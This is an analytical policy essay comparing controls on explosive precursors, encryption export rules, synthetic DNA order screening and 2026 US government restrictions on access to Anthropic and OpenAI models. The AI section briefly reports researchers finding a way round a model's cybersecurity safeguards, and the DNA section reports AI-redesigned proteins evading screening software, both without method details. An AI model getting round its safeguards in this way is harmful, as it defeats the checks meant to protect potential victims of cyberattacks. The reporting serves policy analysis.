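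A ban would burden every private user but require the least judgement from shop staff. A licence would preserve access for people with a good reason, but the government would have to pay for an office to assess applicants. Record-keeping and reporting would burden buyers least but do little to stop a first-time buyer who seemed ordinary. The committee compared these trade-offs qualitatively because it lacked the data to estimate how many attacks each option would prevent.

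The committee concluded that federal controls concentrated on manufacturers, large stores of chemicals and transport, and covered too little of retail sales, especially online. It recommended more oversight of those sales, but asked the Department of Homeland Security for a detailed analysis of costs and benefits before anyone chose between mandatory and voluntary measures. The department had been slow to introduce an earlier mandatory control. Congress ordered it in 2007 to register buyers and sellers of one common fertiliser, and it proposed rules in 2011 but had not completed them when the committee reported.

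Federal policy has since relied more on voluntary action. In 2022 the FBI and the government's infrastructure-security agency, CISA, launched Operation Flashpoint, which teaches shops to recognise and report suspicious purchases. In July 2023 Congress let the legal authority expire for standards that had required high-risk chemical plants to protect their stocks against theft and to have certain workers screened for links to terrorism.

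Operation Flashpoint can produce tip-offs with little inconvenience to customers, but a shop that ignores the advice faces no penalty, and an investigator who receives a report has no licence file to consult. The government could learn how much this matters by sending test buyers to trained shops and similar untrained ones, and comparing how often each group reports them.

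## Export controls on encryption software

Guns and ingredients for explosives are physical goods, so a seller who refuses a customer keeps the product from him at least for a while. Software costs almost nothing to copy, so one copy abroad can supply everyone there. Until 2000 the United States nevertheless restricted who outside the US and Canada could obtain strong encryption software.

Encryption scrambles information so that only someone with the right key can read it. It protects bank transfers and trade secrets, but also hides the messages of armies, terrorists and drug smugglers. The National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications, did not want its targets to use it. "Misuse" in this case means use by anyone the US government wanted to listen to, though other governments would not accept that definition.

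### Software on the Munitions List

The National Research Council's *Export Controls* (1996), a chapter from an expert committee's report on encryption policy, describes the rules. The State Department's Munitions List of military goods included software that could keep information secret. An exporter generally needed a licence for a particular foreign recipient and purpose. The sales contract had to bind the buyer to conditions, such as a ban on resale to another country, and an exporter who made no reasonable effort to enforce them could be prosecuted.

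The Commerce Department ran a looser list for goods with both civilian and military uses. The department had to decide on an application within 120 days and consider whether foreign companies sold an equivalent, and its decisions could be challenged in court. The State Department had no deadline, could ignore foreign equivalents and faced no judicial review. It did make exceptions for some low-risk uses, letting banks buy encryption of any strength for money transactions and usually granting licences to American-controlled firms abroad for their own use.

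In 1992 the government agreed with a trade group, the Software Publishers Association, to move mass-market software to the Commerce list if its keys were only 40 bits long. Each extra bit doubles the number of possible keys, and so doubles the work of trying them all. A 40-bit key has about 1.1 trillion possible values, and a 56-bit key, then a common commercial standard, has 65,536 times as many.

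The committee found no analysis behind the choice of 40 bits and thought it was probably a political compromise. In January 1996 a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology broke a 40-bit message in eight days on one $83,000 computer. Trying every 40-bit key would have taken that machine about 15 days, while trying every 56-bit key would have taken about 2,700 years.

These "export-grade" products also weakened security in the United States, where no law limited encryption. American technology companies made about half their sales abroad, and supporting two versions of a product was expensive. Netscape sold a strong version of its web browser in American shops, but the version on its website had to be weak because foreigners could download it. Most Americans downloaded the weak version because it was more convenient.

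### PGP, a book and a disk

Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, wrote PGP (Pretty Good Privacy), a free program for encrypting email. In 1991 somebody else posted it to an internet discussion group, and it soon spread abroad, although Zimmermann had told people not to use it outside the United States. By 1993 he was under criminal investigation for possible export violations. The Justice Department closed the case in January 1996 without charging him.

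According to the committee, the government's view was that two copies of a good encryption program abroad were no threat to national security, but 20 million might be. But a government can't tell at the start which program will reach 20 million users, and prosecuting the author later does not remove any copies.

Another dispute concerned *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook by Bruce Schneier that printed working source code, the program text that programmers write. When the engineer Philip Karn asked whether he could export it, the State Department allowed the book but not a disk containing the same code. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book.

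The National Research Council committee saw some logic in treating printed and electronic source code differently. Typing in printed code takes effort and introduces mistakes, and a policy of denial relies on many such partial barriers. But only one person has to convert the code, because everyone else can copy the result. In 1997 volunteers in Europe scanned printed books of PGP's source code, which its publisher could lawfully export, and released an international version.

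### Foreign products and the 1996 report

Opponents of the controls also argued that foreigners could buy encryption elsewhere. Trusted Information Systems, an American security company, counted 1,181 encryption products worldwide by March 1996, many of them foreign. It had obtained physical copies of fewer than a tenth of the products for which it held brochures. The committee read some of the foreign manuals and found serious weaknesses in the products. One accepted a key of a single character. The committee had no reason to think specialised American products were better on average.

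The Commerce Department and NSA found no foreign general-purpose software with encryption built in. An office that wanted strong encryption inside its ordinary email or spreadsheet program therefore still depended on American suppliers, although a determined user could get strong encryption from abroad.

The committee thought widespread encryption was inevitable in the long run and that its advantages outweighed its disadvantages. In the National Academies Press' *Executive Summary*, it advised the government to relax the controls gradually, starting by making 56-bit products easy to export, and to keep some controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt. The 56-bit threshold would not have stayed adequate for long. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

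President Clinton moved control of non-military encryption exports to the Commerce Department in December 1996. The change had a limited effect because the department wrote special rules for encryption. Unlike other software, encryption software remained controlled even if it was publicly available or foreign companies already supplied it. Posting it on a website that foreigners could reach counted as an export unless the owner took precautions to keep them out.

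### Bernstein and code as speech

As a doctoral student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein devised an encryption method and described it in an academic paper, in source code and in English instructions. He asked the State Department whether he needed a licence to publish them. The department said he needed one for all three, though it later dropped the claim about the paper. Bernstein sued in 1995, and a federal district court ruled in 1996 that the source code was speech protected by the First Amendment.

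The government argued that it was controlling what the code did, regardless of the ideas it expressed. Two of the three Ninth Circuit judges in *Bernstein v. USDOJ* (1999) rejected this argument. They reasoned that programmers write source code for other people to read as well as for computers to run, and that cryptographers use it as mathematicians use equations. Requiring a licence to publish it was therefore a "prior restraint", a restriction on speech before it occurs, which American courts rarely allow.

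The majority held that the licensing rules were unconstitutional because they gave officials too much discretion and applicants too little protection. Officials could refuse a licence on the vague ground that an export was inconsistent with national security or foreign policy. They had 90 days to decide an application or refer it to the President, who had no deadline, and no court could review the final decision. The dissenting judge regarded the export of source code mainly as conduct, and thought Bernstein was not entitled to challenge the rules as a whole.

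The ruling was narrower than the slogan "code is speech" suggests, because the judges expressed no opinion on object code, the machine-readable form in which companies usually sell software. FindLaw's *Controls on Export of Encryption Source Code in Jeopardy* (1999), a legal commentary from the following week, predicted that if the decision stood, it would force the government to rethink its encryption policy.

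According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice*, the court withdrew the opinion so that a larger panel could rehear the case, then dismissed the appeal in April 2000 because the government had changed the rules again. The same month another appeal court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code, but it did not decide whether the export rules were lawful.

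The new rules took effect in January 2000. Companies could export mass-market encryption of any strength to most countries after a single review, and programmers could post open source code online once they had notified the government. Some controls remained, including those on exports to a few hostile countries.

### What the agencies gained

Senior intelligence officials told the National Research Council committee that encryption would spread eventually, so the controls were meant to delay it. Licensing also let the NSA examine American products in detail before foreigners bought them. Supporters of the controls pointed out that few foreign businesses used encryption and that much of the traffic the agencies intercepted was still unencrypted. The committee agreed that the controls had slowed adoption abroad. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales,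 and foreign companies had not filled the gap left by the controls.

The size of the delay is much harder to establish. Few Americans used encryption either, although the law did not restrict it in the United States, so foreigners may not have been interested in it. But the United States is an imperfect comparison, because the controls had weakened American products too and may have partly caused the low use at home.

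The FBI told the committee that export controls may well have slowed the sale of encryption products within the United States, which would have helped police who rely on wiretaps. But according to *Basic Principles of Current National Cryptography Policy*, a list of the Clinton administration's positions, the administration did not seek to restrict domestic use in any way. Under that policy, any slowdown in domestic sales was a side effect of the controls, not an aim.

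The delay also affected some targets more than others. Major powers designed their own encryption, some of it unbreakable in practice. The controls were more likely to affect small companies and poorer governments, which lacked the resources to design their own. If the most important targets were also the best equipped, the agencies lost a larger share of their valuable intelligence than of their intercepts overall.

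Thirteen of the 16 committee members had security clearance, and they concluded that the public could debate the policy sensibly without classified material. That may be true of the policy's general direction, but it is less true of its net benefit, because nobody outside the agencies can compare the value of the intercepted messages with the harm to legitimate users.

Licensing statistics were also inconclusive. Officials reported approving nearly all applications within weeks. Companies replied that they did not apply when officials had informally told them to expect a refusal, and that the negotiations before an application took far longer than the decision. Some companies would criticise the system only in confidence, for fear of harming their next application.

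### What companies lost

Trade groups for the affected companies produced most of the estimates of lost business:

| Source of the estimate | Amount | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Software Publishers Association, citing a National Computer Security Association survey | $160 million | Known losses in 1993 |
| Business Software Alliance | $6–9 billion | Revenue at risk, as estimated in 1993 |
| Computer Systems Policy Project | $3–6 billion | Encryption products: possible loss of revenue in 2000 |
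| Computer Systems Policy Project | $30–60 billion | Associated computer systems: possible loss of revenue in 2000 |

Only the first row covers losses that companies said had already happened. The other rows cover sales that companies might lose. Officials considered the industry's figures greatly overstated. The committee could not determine the size of the affected market to within a factor of 100. It regarded a few hundred million dollars a year as a plausible minimum for the size of that market, not for the sales lost.

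The range is so wide partly because encryption is usually a small feature of a larger product. If a foreign company rejects a $1 million computer system because its encryption is too weak, the seller loses the whole $1 million. But the buyer may have had other reasons for rejecting it, or may never have invited an American company to bid.

### Weak encryption on websites in 2015

The industry's estimates leave out a security problem that appeared 15 years after the government relaxed the rules. Many web servers still supported weak, export-grade encryption so that old foreign browsers could connect. In 2015 researchers disclosed two flaws, FREAK in March and Logjam in May, that could expose modern users to this encryption.

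The FREAK figures below come from a scan of the internet for affected servers by Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015). The Logjam figures come from Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015). A trusted website is one whose security certificate browsers accept.

| Share of servers affected at disclosure | FREAK | Logjam |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted secure websites | 36.7% | 3.4% |
| The million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.4% |
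| All secure web servers | 26.3% | – |
| Mail servers, depending on type | – | 8.4–14.8% |

The scan included about 14 million trusted websites, according to the cryptographer Matthew Green's *Attack of the week* (2015), so FREAK affected roughly five million. The NSA's public website was among those exposed. Researchers broke its weak key for about $100, according to Virus Bulletin's *FREAK attack takes HTTPS connections back to 1990s security* (2015), but this gave them no access to the agency's internal network.

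These figures measure exposure, and nobody knows how many people were harmed by criminals or spies in this way. An attacker also had to be able to intercept the victim's connection. FREAK depended on programming errors in browsers as well as on the export rules, but without the rules there would have been little reason to build the weak option. Bhargavan, who discovered FREAK, has since warned in a talk that obsolete encryption can cause harm decades later. A later scan found that the share of trusted websites exposed to FREAK had fallen to 6.5 per cent, so most operators evidently did not need the weak option.

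### Why the controls did not last

Software is easy to copy, so the controls were almost useless against anyone willing to install a separate program. PGP was available free from 1991, but many people who used ordinary browsers had weak encryption until about 2000. Most customers, especially companies, wanted encryption built into products from a supplier that would maintain them. The government could therefore still slow the adoption of strong encryption by regulating a few large American companies, much as it had briefly disrupted the methamphetamine trade by closing two chemical suppliers.

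NSA's influence over encryption companies depended on American companies staying dominant, and the controls gave customers a reason to buy elsewhere. For example, when an American bank wanted encryption for its branch in China, the State Department delayed the export because of China's human rights record, and a Swiss company won the contract. Even one country with weak controls could have become the base for a competitor, and NSA would have had less influence over that company and known less about its products.

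Encryption also differs from most restricted goods because its legitimate use prevents harm. One multinational told the committee that intruders had copied files at a customer support office in China. Encryption would have limited the damage, but the export rules made it hard to install there because a Chinese company owned the site. As business moved online, more people needed this protection. If legitimate use grows tenfold while the harm from misuse stays the same, the value ratio falls to a tenth, and a control has to be ten times better targeted to pass the same test.

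Free-speech law constrained the American government in a way that does not apply to pesticides or fertiliser. An American licence for something that counts as speech needs clear criteria, a short deadline and a route to a court, and the encryption rules had none of these for difficult cases. A better procedure might have answered the Ninth Circuit judges' objections, which is also relevant to the 2026 export order on AI models. It would not have undone the spread of PGP or made foreign customers accept 40-bit keys. The government relaxed the controls before any court had issued a final ruling, under pressure from both industry and Bernstein's lawsuit, so it is unclear how much the lawsuit contributed.

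## Screening orders for synthetic DNA

People can easily copy a virus's genome as a text file, but to use it in a laboratory they need the DNA itself. Companies synthesise DNA to order for laboratories, which use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and better crops. A tiny share of orders could help someone make a dangerous virus or toxin, so many suppliers screen orders before shipping.

In 2002 researchers showed that they could make poliovirus from synthetic DNA. Epstein, Williams and Sharkey (2026), in *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies*, describe what followed as a series of reactive steps by companies and the federal government. The first, in the mid-2000s, was screening software that suppliers could choose to use.

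### What a supplier checks

A biologist designs a sequence on a computer and uploads it to a supplier's website. A supplier that screens then takes roughly four steps:

1. Software compares the sequence with databases of known pathogens and toxins, and flags any close match as a "sequence of concern".
2. A biologist on the supplier's staff looks at the flagged order, because dangerous organisms share many genes with harmless relatives.
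3. The supplier checks who the customer is and whether he has a legitimate use for the sequence, such as vaccine research at a recognised laboratory.
4. The supplier fills the order, asks for more information, or refuses it and reports the customer.

Neither the sequence check nor the customer check would work well alone. A vaccine developer and a terrorist could order the same sequence, and the software that checks sequences cannot tell them apart. Investigating every customer closely would burden thousands of laboratories that order nothing dangerous. With both checks, the supplier can limit close investigation to the few customers who order dangerous sequences. A shop assistant selling explosive ingredients has much less information to judge by, because a bomb-maker and a gardener may buy the same product in the same quantity.

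### Why governments control this step

DNA synthesis takes specialised equipment and expertise, so relatively few companies sell it. Officials can watch those companies more easily than they can watch every laboratory. The Drug Enforcement Administration had a similar advantage in 1995, when it disrupted methamphetamine production by closing two chemical suppliers. DNA is a physical product, so a customer who is refused must find another source to get it. People with different plans for misuse may all need to order DNA, including those who design a sequence with an AI model, so screening orders can catch them whatever software they used. AI developers have also begun to check the users of biological tools.

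DNA suppliers are not the only source of dangerous biological material. In 王's *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (2026), a Chinese account of a news report in *Science*, Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University points out that biologists have many ways of altering DNA without making it from scratch. She considers screening necessary but also wants more money for vaccines and hospital preparedness, which would help against both natural and deliberate epidemics. The UK government has described the added risk from wider access to synthetic DNA as "a small increase". A small increase in the chance of an epidemic can justify a control only if the control is cheap.

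### Two tests of screening

Rey Edison, Kevin Esvelt and a colleague at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested 38 suppliers by placing disguised orders for fragments of a dangerous virus. They reported in 2024 that 36 had filled the orders.

Most people lack the skill to turn fragments into a working virus. The test also counted small and large suppliers equally, so it does not show what share of the market would have caught the orders. Esvelt has campaigned for stricter screening and helped to create SecureDNA, a free screening system, so he is not neutral. But someone planning to misuse DNA needs only one supplier to make a mistake, and a failure rate of 95 per cent is too high for these caveats to change the conclusion much. At the time of the test, screening was probably stopping careless buyers more than determined ones.

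The second test examined only the screening software. Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and colleagues (2025, *Science*) used AI tools to redesign 72 harmful proteins, producing more than 70,000 altered versions, and ran the corresponding DNA sequences through four screening programs. The programs could not reliably detect the altered versions. The researchers told the developers privately, and after repairs the programs caught an average of 97 per cent of the versions most likely to work like the originals. Other scientists must apply to see the researchers' most sensitive data.

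The researchers worked entirely on computers. Hindustan Times' *Biosecurity needs upkeep. India can make it affordable* notes that they did not show that any of the designs would be dangerous, and that the screening companies had released their fixes before the paper appeared. The result is encouraging because a fix to screening software can, within weeks, reach every supplier that uses it. But each supplier has to install the update, and somebody has to pay for future updates. A 97 per cent detection rate in a test that the developers knew about may also overstate how well the programs would handle a new method.

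*It's Not Safe to Leave Biosecurity to the Honor System*, an opinion piece in The Scientist from a DNA supplier, similarly argues that comparing an order with a database of known pathogens works when the threat resembles something in the database. It adds that AI is helping scientists create sequences that resemble nothing in nature.

*Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Joshua, Janika and Tessa, 2026) sets out Sentinel Bio's goals for 2030. The charity, which funds work on screening, wants more than 80 per cent of suppliers to screen both orders and customers, and 90 per cent of suppliers to identify dangerous sequences in realistic tests. If 80 per cent of suppliers screened and 90 per cent of those caught a given order, 72 per cent of all suppliers would stop it. As with explosive ingredients, refusals do more good if suppliers also report the buyer. If every supplier that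 caught the order reported it, the buyer would have a 28 per cent chance of getting the DNA before the authorities learned of him.

Joshua and colleagues concede that recent technical advances have made screening less adequate on its own, and that they might one day give it lower priority. Their organisation has promoted screening for years, which makes the concession somewhat more credible.

### American rules, before and after November 2026

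The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) published the first American screening requirement in April 2024. OSTP's *Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2024) required federal agencies to fund research only on the condition that laboratories bought synthetic DNA from suppliers that followed the framework. Suppliers vouched for their own compliance. In May 2025 President Trump ordered agencies to revise or replace the framework, according to a US health department notice, ASPR's *2024 OSTP Framework for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening*. The replacement was due that August and arrived 15 months late, on 5 November 2026.

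NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security charity, describes the new policy. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research must buy synthetic DNA, RNA and synthesis machines from certified suppliers. To qualify, a supplier has to:

- screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides, the chemical units of DNA, with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified
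- verify its customers
- report flagged orders
- keep records for at least eight years.

NIST will write the standards, maintain the list of dangerous sequences and run its own surprise tests. The companies that operate the screening software must report flagged orders directly to authorities such as the FBI. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years, and one researcher's violation can count against a whole university. The policy is being phased in and takes full effect in October 2027.

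Replacing self-certification with outside testing addresses the weakness that the 2024 exercise exposed. But NIST's duties depend on funding, and Drew Endy of Stanford University told *Science* that the agency has a lot to do in a short time without being certain of getting it. A later president could also revise the policy, since Congress has not written it into law.

The biggest gap is that companies, privately funded laboratories and individuals can still buy from suppliers that don't screen orders. NTI notes that the policy encourages suppliers to screen all orders but has no way to make them. Suppliers that serve both publicly funded and private customers may find it simpler to screen everyone. Those that serve only private customers have little reason to pay for screening, and can undercut the suppliers that do.

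Congress could close the gap. In January 2026, Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced the *Biosecurity Modernization and Innovation Act of 2026*, which would direct the Commerce Department to regulate all suppliers. According to AEI's *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, it would also provide for audits and adversarial tests. A House bill, H.R. 10197, has similar aims. NTI wants the sponsors to merge the two bills and pass the result early in the next Congress, which begins in January 2027. Any bill that has not passed by then lapses, and its sponsors have to reintroduce it.

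In June 2026 researchers, former officials and business leaders published an open letter calling for mandatory screening. *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026), by FAI, a think tank that helped to organise the letter, lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Microsoft AI among the signatories, along with American DNA manufacturers. Such broad support is unusual for a new regulation. Both groups of companies would benefit from it, though that doesn't make the argument wrong. Manufacturers that already screen want their rivals to bear the same cost, and AI developers gain from a safeguard that another industry operates.

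### Europe and the United Kingdom

The European Commission proposed a Biotech Act in December 2025, arguing that national rules on screening differ or do not exist. The act would introduce common rules on screening and reporting for certain high-risk products and for synthesis machines, according to *EU Biotech Act*, a summary by the law firm White & Case. The European Parliament and the member states still have to agree on the text.

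The Commission did not carry out the full impact assessment that normally precedes a law of this size. Baker McKenzie's *EU Biotech Act Unveiled* (2025) reports that the Commission cited "political urgency" and published a staff working document instead, which concerned some of those affected. RAND's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* partly makes up for the missing assessment by comparing three approaches: voluntary guidance, making screening a condition of EU research funding and public purchasing, and a mandatory EU-wide rule.

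Britain published voluntary screening guidance for suppliers and laboratories in October 2024. The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026) reported in August, citing unnamed sources, that ministers were considering a law. One option was to amend existing legislation to make screening compulsory.

| Measure | Status in November 2026 | Whom it binds |
|---|---|---|
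| US national policy | Issued; full force in October 2027 | Laboratories with federal life sciences money, and suppliers that want to sell to them |
| US bills (S. 3741 and H.R. 10197) | Before Congress | Nobody yet |
| European Biotech Act | Proposal | Nobody yet |
| UK guidance | Published in 2024 | Nobody; it is voluntary |
| UK legislation | Under discussion | Nobody yet |

The only binding rule in the table is a condition on American government grants. It applies to scientists at institutions that the government already funds and monitors, who are among the people least likely to misuse DNA. The rule can reduce misuse by others only if it leads suppliers to screen all their customers.

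### When one country screens and another does not

DNA is light and keeps well in the post, so a buyer refused by suppliers in one country can order from another country. Oregon's restrictions on cold medicine had the same weakness, even though residents had to drive to the next state to buy it. Uneven rules also put the most careful suppliers at a disadvantage, because they pay for software and expert staff and lose orders to foreign competitors that deliver sooner and ask fewer questions. If enough customers leave, a strict national rule could shift production to countries where nobody checks orders, and the authorities would learn less about suspicious ones.

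The 2026 American policy restricts what American laboratories can buy, so a foreign supplier that wants their business has to screen. This is an advantage over the encryption controls, which bound American sellers. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, argues that access to the American market could spread screening around the world without a treaty. This is plausible for large exporters, but a supplier with no American customers would have no such incentive. A large supplier could also offer both screened and unscreened services unless the rules required it to screen all its orders.

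### What rules on pathogens did to research

Stricter American rules on the pathogens themselves provide the closest measured example of the burden on scientists. After the anthrax letters of 2001, which infected 22 people and killed five, Congress tightened control over listed dangerous microbes and toxins, known as "select agents". Laboratories that kept them had to register with the government and secure their stocks, and staff needed FBI clearance.

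Beatrice Dias and colleagues (2010), in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, compared research on anthrax and Ebola before and after the change. They counted the papers published for each million dollars of American research funding:

| Subject | Papers per $1 million before | Papers per $1 million after | Funding per paper before | Funding per paper after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
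| Anthrax | 17 | 3 | $59,000 | $333,000 |
| Ebola | 14 | 6 | $71,000 | $167,000 |

On this measure, an anthrax paper became more than five times as expensive and an Ebola paper more than twice as expensive. Authors also left the field faster than before, while scientists working on a bacterium outside the list did not.

The rules probably did not cause the whole increase. The government spent far more on these diseases after 2001, and some of the money went into buildings, equipment and the development of medicines, which produce few papers. A sudden rise in funding also tends to pay for weaker projects. The number of papers still rose, more scientists joined the field, and American work on Ebola involved more foreign partners than before. Compliance may still have been expensive, but we cannot use the table to separate its cost from the effects of the spending boom.

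### What screening costs

DNA screening should cost scientists much less than the select-agent rules, because it affects only their purchases of DNA. The cost depends mainly on how often a person has to review an order. Suppose suppliers receive 10 million orders a year and use free screening software. If 2% of orders need an hour of a biologist's time at $75 an hour, review adds an average of $1.50 per order. If checking a new customer costs $20 and each customer places 20 orders, that adds another $1. Screening would then cost $2.50 per order, or $25 million a year.

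Delays could cost far more than the screening itself. If each of the 200,000 flagged orders held up a project for two days, and each lost day cost the laboratory $500, the total would be $200 million, eight times the cost of screening. These figures are invented, but they show why a supplier's accounts are a poor guide to the burden on its customers. Joshua and colleagues include low cost and little friction for legitimate buyers among their goals for 2030, and little friction may be harder to achieve.

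Righetti's central estimate was that, without precautions, future AI systems could add about $100 billion a year in expected harm from deliberately caused epidemics. Even if the true figure were only $1 billion, screening at a total cost of $225 million would pay for itself if it prevented 22.5 per cent of the harm. Without the delays, the cost would fall to $25 million, and screening would have to prevent only 2.5 per cent. Suppliers would therefore strengthen the case for screening more by answering flagged customers within hours than by finding cheaper software.

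Screening burdens some customers more than others. Laboratories that study dangerous diseases will trigger most of the flags, although their work on vaccines and tests helps defend against epidemics. A new company, or a university unknown to the supplier, may find it harder than a famous institute to prove its good faith. Esvelt expects the American policy to give universities' biosafety officers a lot of extra work.

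### Whom and what to exempt

Many flagged sequences are harmless. For example, a gene that helps a dangerous bacterium digest sugar may be nearly identical to one in a species that lives in the human gut. In September 2024 the White House revised its framework to let suppliers exempt sequences that come from a listed organism but pose no known risk. *6 Key Actions for Compliance* (Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, 2025) explains the exemption to suppliers. If half of the flagged orders in the example qualified, and software could recognise them, exemptions would save about $107 million of the $225 million. Reviewers would also have more time for the orders that deserve attention, and might take each flag more seriously if fewer were false.

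A sequence with "no known risk" may still have one that nobody has found yet. A list of exemptions can also go out of date as biologists learn what a gene does, and if each supplier draws up its own list, one may exempt a sequence that another would investigate. The 2026 policy deals with this inconsistency by putting NIST in charge of the list of dangerous sequences. Exempting sequences with no known risk seems right on balance, provided that someone reviews the exemptions regularly and suppliers keep records of the orders, so that investigators can go back to them if an exemption turns out to be a mistake.

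The case for exempting whole groups of customers is weaker. The EU's rules on explosive ingredients spare regular customers from repeating the same answers, and a standing approval could reasonably do the same for scientists at a university with its own safety committee. But the largest exemption in American policy covers everyone without a federal grant, regardless of how dangerous the buyer or the sequence is. It exists because the White House could attach conditions to grants without waiting for Congress.

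### Machines that make DNA in the laboratory

A benchtop synthesiser lets a laboratory make its own DNA. Scientists like these machines because they can get a sequence sooner and don't have to share an unpublished design with a supplier. But if many laboratories owned one, controls at DNA suppliers would cover a shrinking share of the DNA that people use. The supply of synthetic DNA would then become dispersed, as encryption software did, but more slowly, because somebody still has to build and sell each machine.

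The 2024 framework covered the sale of DNA synthesis machines. The 2026 policy also requires new machines to block any job that verified screening software has not authorised, with limited exceptions for offline work. This moves the check from the companies that make DNA to the manufacturers of the machines, who are also few. The European proposal also covers the machines.

Manufacturers can build the check into a new synthesiser much more easily than they can add it to one already in a laboratory. Gronvall notes that the American policy applies only to new machines, and that it encourages manufacturers to buy back or exchange old ones but does not require it. Joshua and colleagues write that, as far as they know, nobody works full-time on securing the machines. Sentinel Bio hopes to have the supply of DNA secured by 2030, but if laboratories keep a synthesiser for ten years, some made without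 the check in 2026 will still be in use in 2036.

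## US government limits on who may use AI models in 2026

A company that runs an AI model on its own servers can cut off every customer within hours, whereas a DNA synthesiser is hard to recall once a laboratory owns it. The American AI company Anthropic cut off access this way on 12 June 2026, after the Commerce Department restricted foreigners' access to its two newest models. Two weeks later, its competitor OpenAI limited the launch of a new model at the government's request. No statute explicitly gave officials power over the release of AI models, so they used export rules with Anthropic and persuasion with OpenAI.

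### From release to shutdown in three days

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. They share one underlying model, which the company says is better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Fable 5 was open to the public and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, so Anthropic supplied it only to selected partners for defending computer systems. Mythos 5 is a different model from Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April.

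Researchers at Amazon then reported a way to make Fable 5 do some cybersecurity work that its safeguards were meant to block. At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a licence before any foreign national could use either model. The rule covered foreigners inside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. The letter gave no details of the security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The company could not reliably check its users' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone. It reportedly had as little as 90 minutes to comply, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*.

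On 26 June the government let some American organisations, which DW describes as a small group of cybersecurity firms, use Mythos 5 again. The Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. In return, Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, coordinate with the government on future models and report malicious activity. Mythos 5 stayed limited to approved US organisations. According to Fortune (2026), the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote that officials had spent the two weeks ensuring that Fable had "alignment" with American interests. Other developers could not learn from this what would get their own models suspended or restored.

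### A licence requirement for one company

The Commerce Department usually publishes changes to its export rules, but it can act faster by privately sending a company an "is informed" letter, which requires that company to get a licence for a certain kind of export. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* explains that officials have often sent such letters to chip companies about particular customers, mostly in China. They had never before used one to restrict access by all foreigners.

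Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the department had cited a rule about military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Yet the licence requirement applied to anyone who was not an American citizen or lawful resident, including a teacher in Mexico who wanted to use Fable 5 for lesson plans. Americans did not need a licence for any use, even if they were criminals.

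Lawyers also disagreed about whether using a model is an export at all. Alan Rozenshtein, a co-author of *Mapping AI Policy*, set out three things the government might be trying to control in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (2026):

- The model's weights, the numbers that make it work, are the clearest case of a technology that export law can cover. But they stay on Anthropic's servers, so a rule about weights would affect the company's foreign staff and not its customers.
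- Some of the model's answers might count as controlled technology if they contained information needed to build or use controlled hacking tools. That could justify blocking those answers, but would justify blocking all foreign access only if Anthropic's filters did not work.
- Access itself is the most doubtful case, because export rules have not traditionally covered foreigners who use American software over the internet. In January the House of Representatives had passed a bill to extend the rules to remote access, which suggests that its members thought existing law fell short.

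Export law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. But the Harvard essay notes that the Commerce Department said in 2016 that potential access to a technology is not a release. The essay adds that someone who types a question into Fable 5 never sees the weights or the source code. The government could reply that a foreign laboratory can send a model huge numbers of questions and train a copy on the answers. The essay answers that people can also reconstruct source code, with effort, from the machine-readable form of a program, yet the rule on releases inside the country excludes that form.

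Rozenshtein considered the legal basis plausible before the letter became public. The later Harvard essay calls that basis novel and uncertain. The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June, a week before the department withdrew it.

### Executive Order 14409

Ten days before the letter, President Trump had chosen a voluntary approach. *Executive Order 14409* (2026), in the Federal Register, told agencies to set up a system by 1 August under which developers could show the government their most capable models before release. It works in three steps:

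1. The National Security Agency (NSA) tests a model's hacking ability with a classified benchmark and decides whether it is a "covered frontier model".
2. The developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before it supplies the model to other trusted partners.
3. The developer and the government together choose the partners who get early access, so that they can strengthen the security of essential services.

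The partners' turn comes after the 30 days, so a public launch could be even later. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns that a voluntary review has gaps if large developers decline to take part or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It adds that a government store of sensitive details about models would attract hackers.

The order states that its section on models does not authorise a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement". Critics therefore saw the Anthropic letter as a reversal. The letter is legally compatible with the order, because that sentence applies only to the section on models and another clause preserves agencies' existing powers. But a developer deciding whether to join the voluntary system now knew that officials could use compulsion within days.

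### The GPT-5.6 launch and the partner list

On 26 June, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol to a small group of partners instead of the public. OpenAI said it had shown the government its plans and the models' abilities, and that officials had requested the limited launch. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" and said the company had intended to give everyone access that day. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a general launch.

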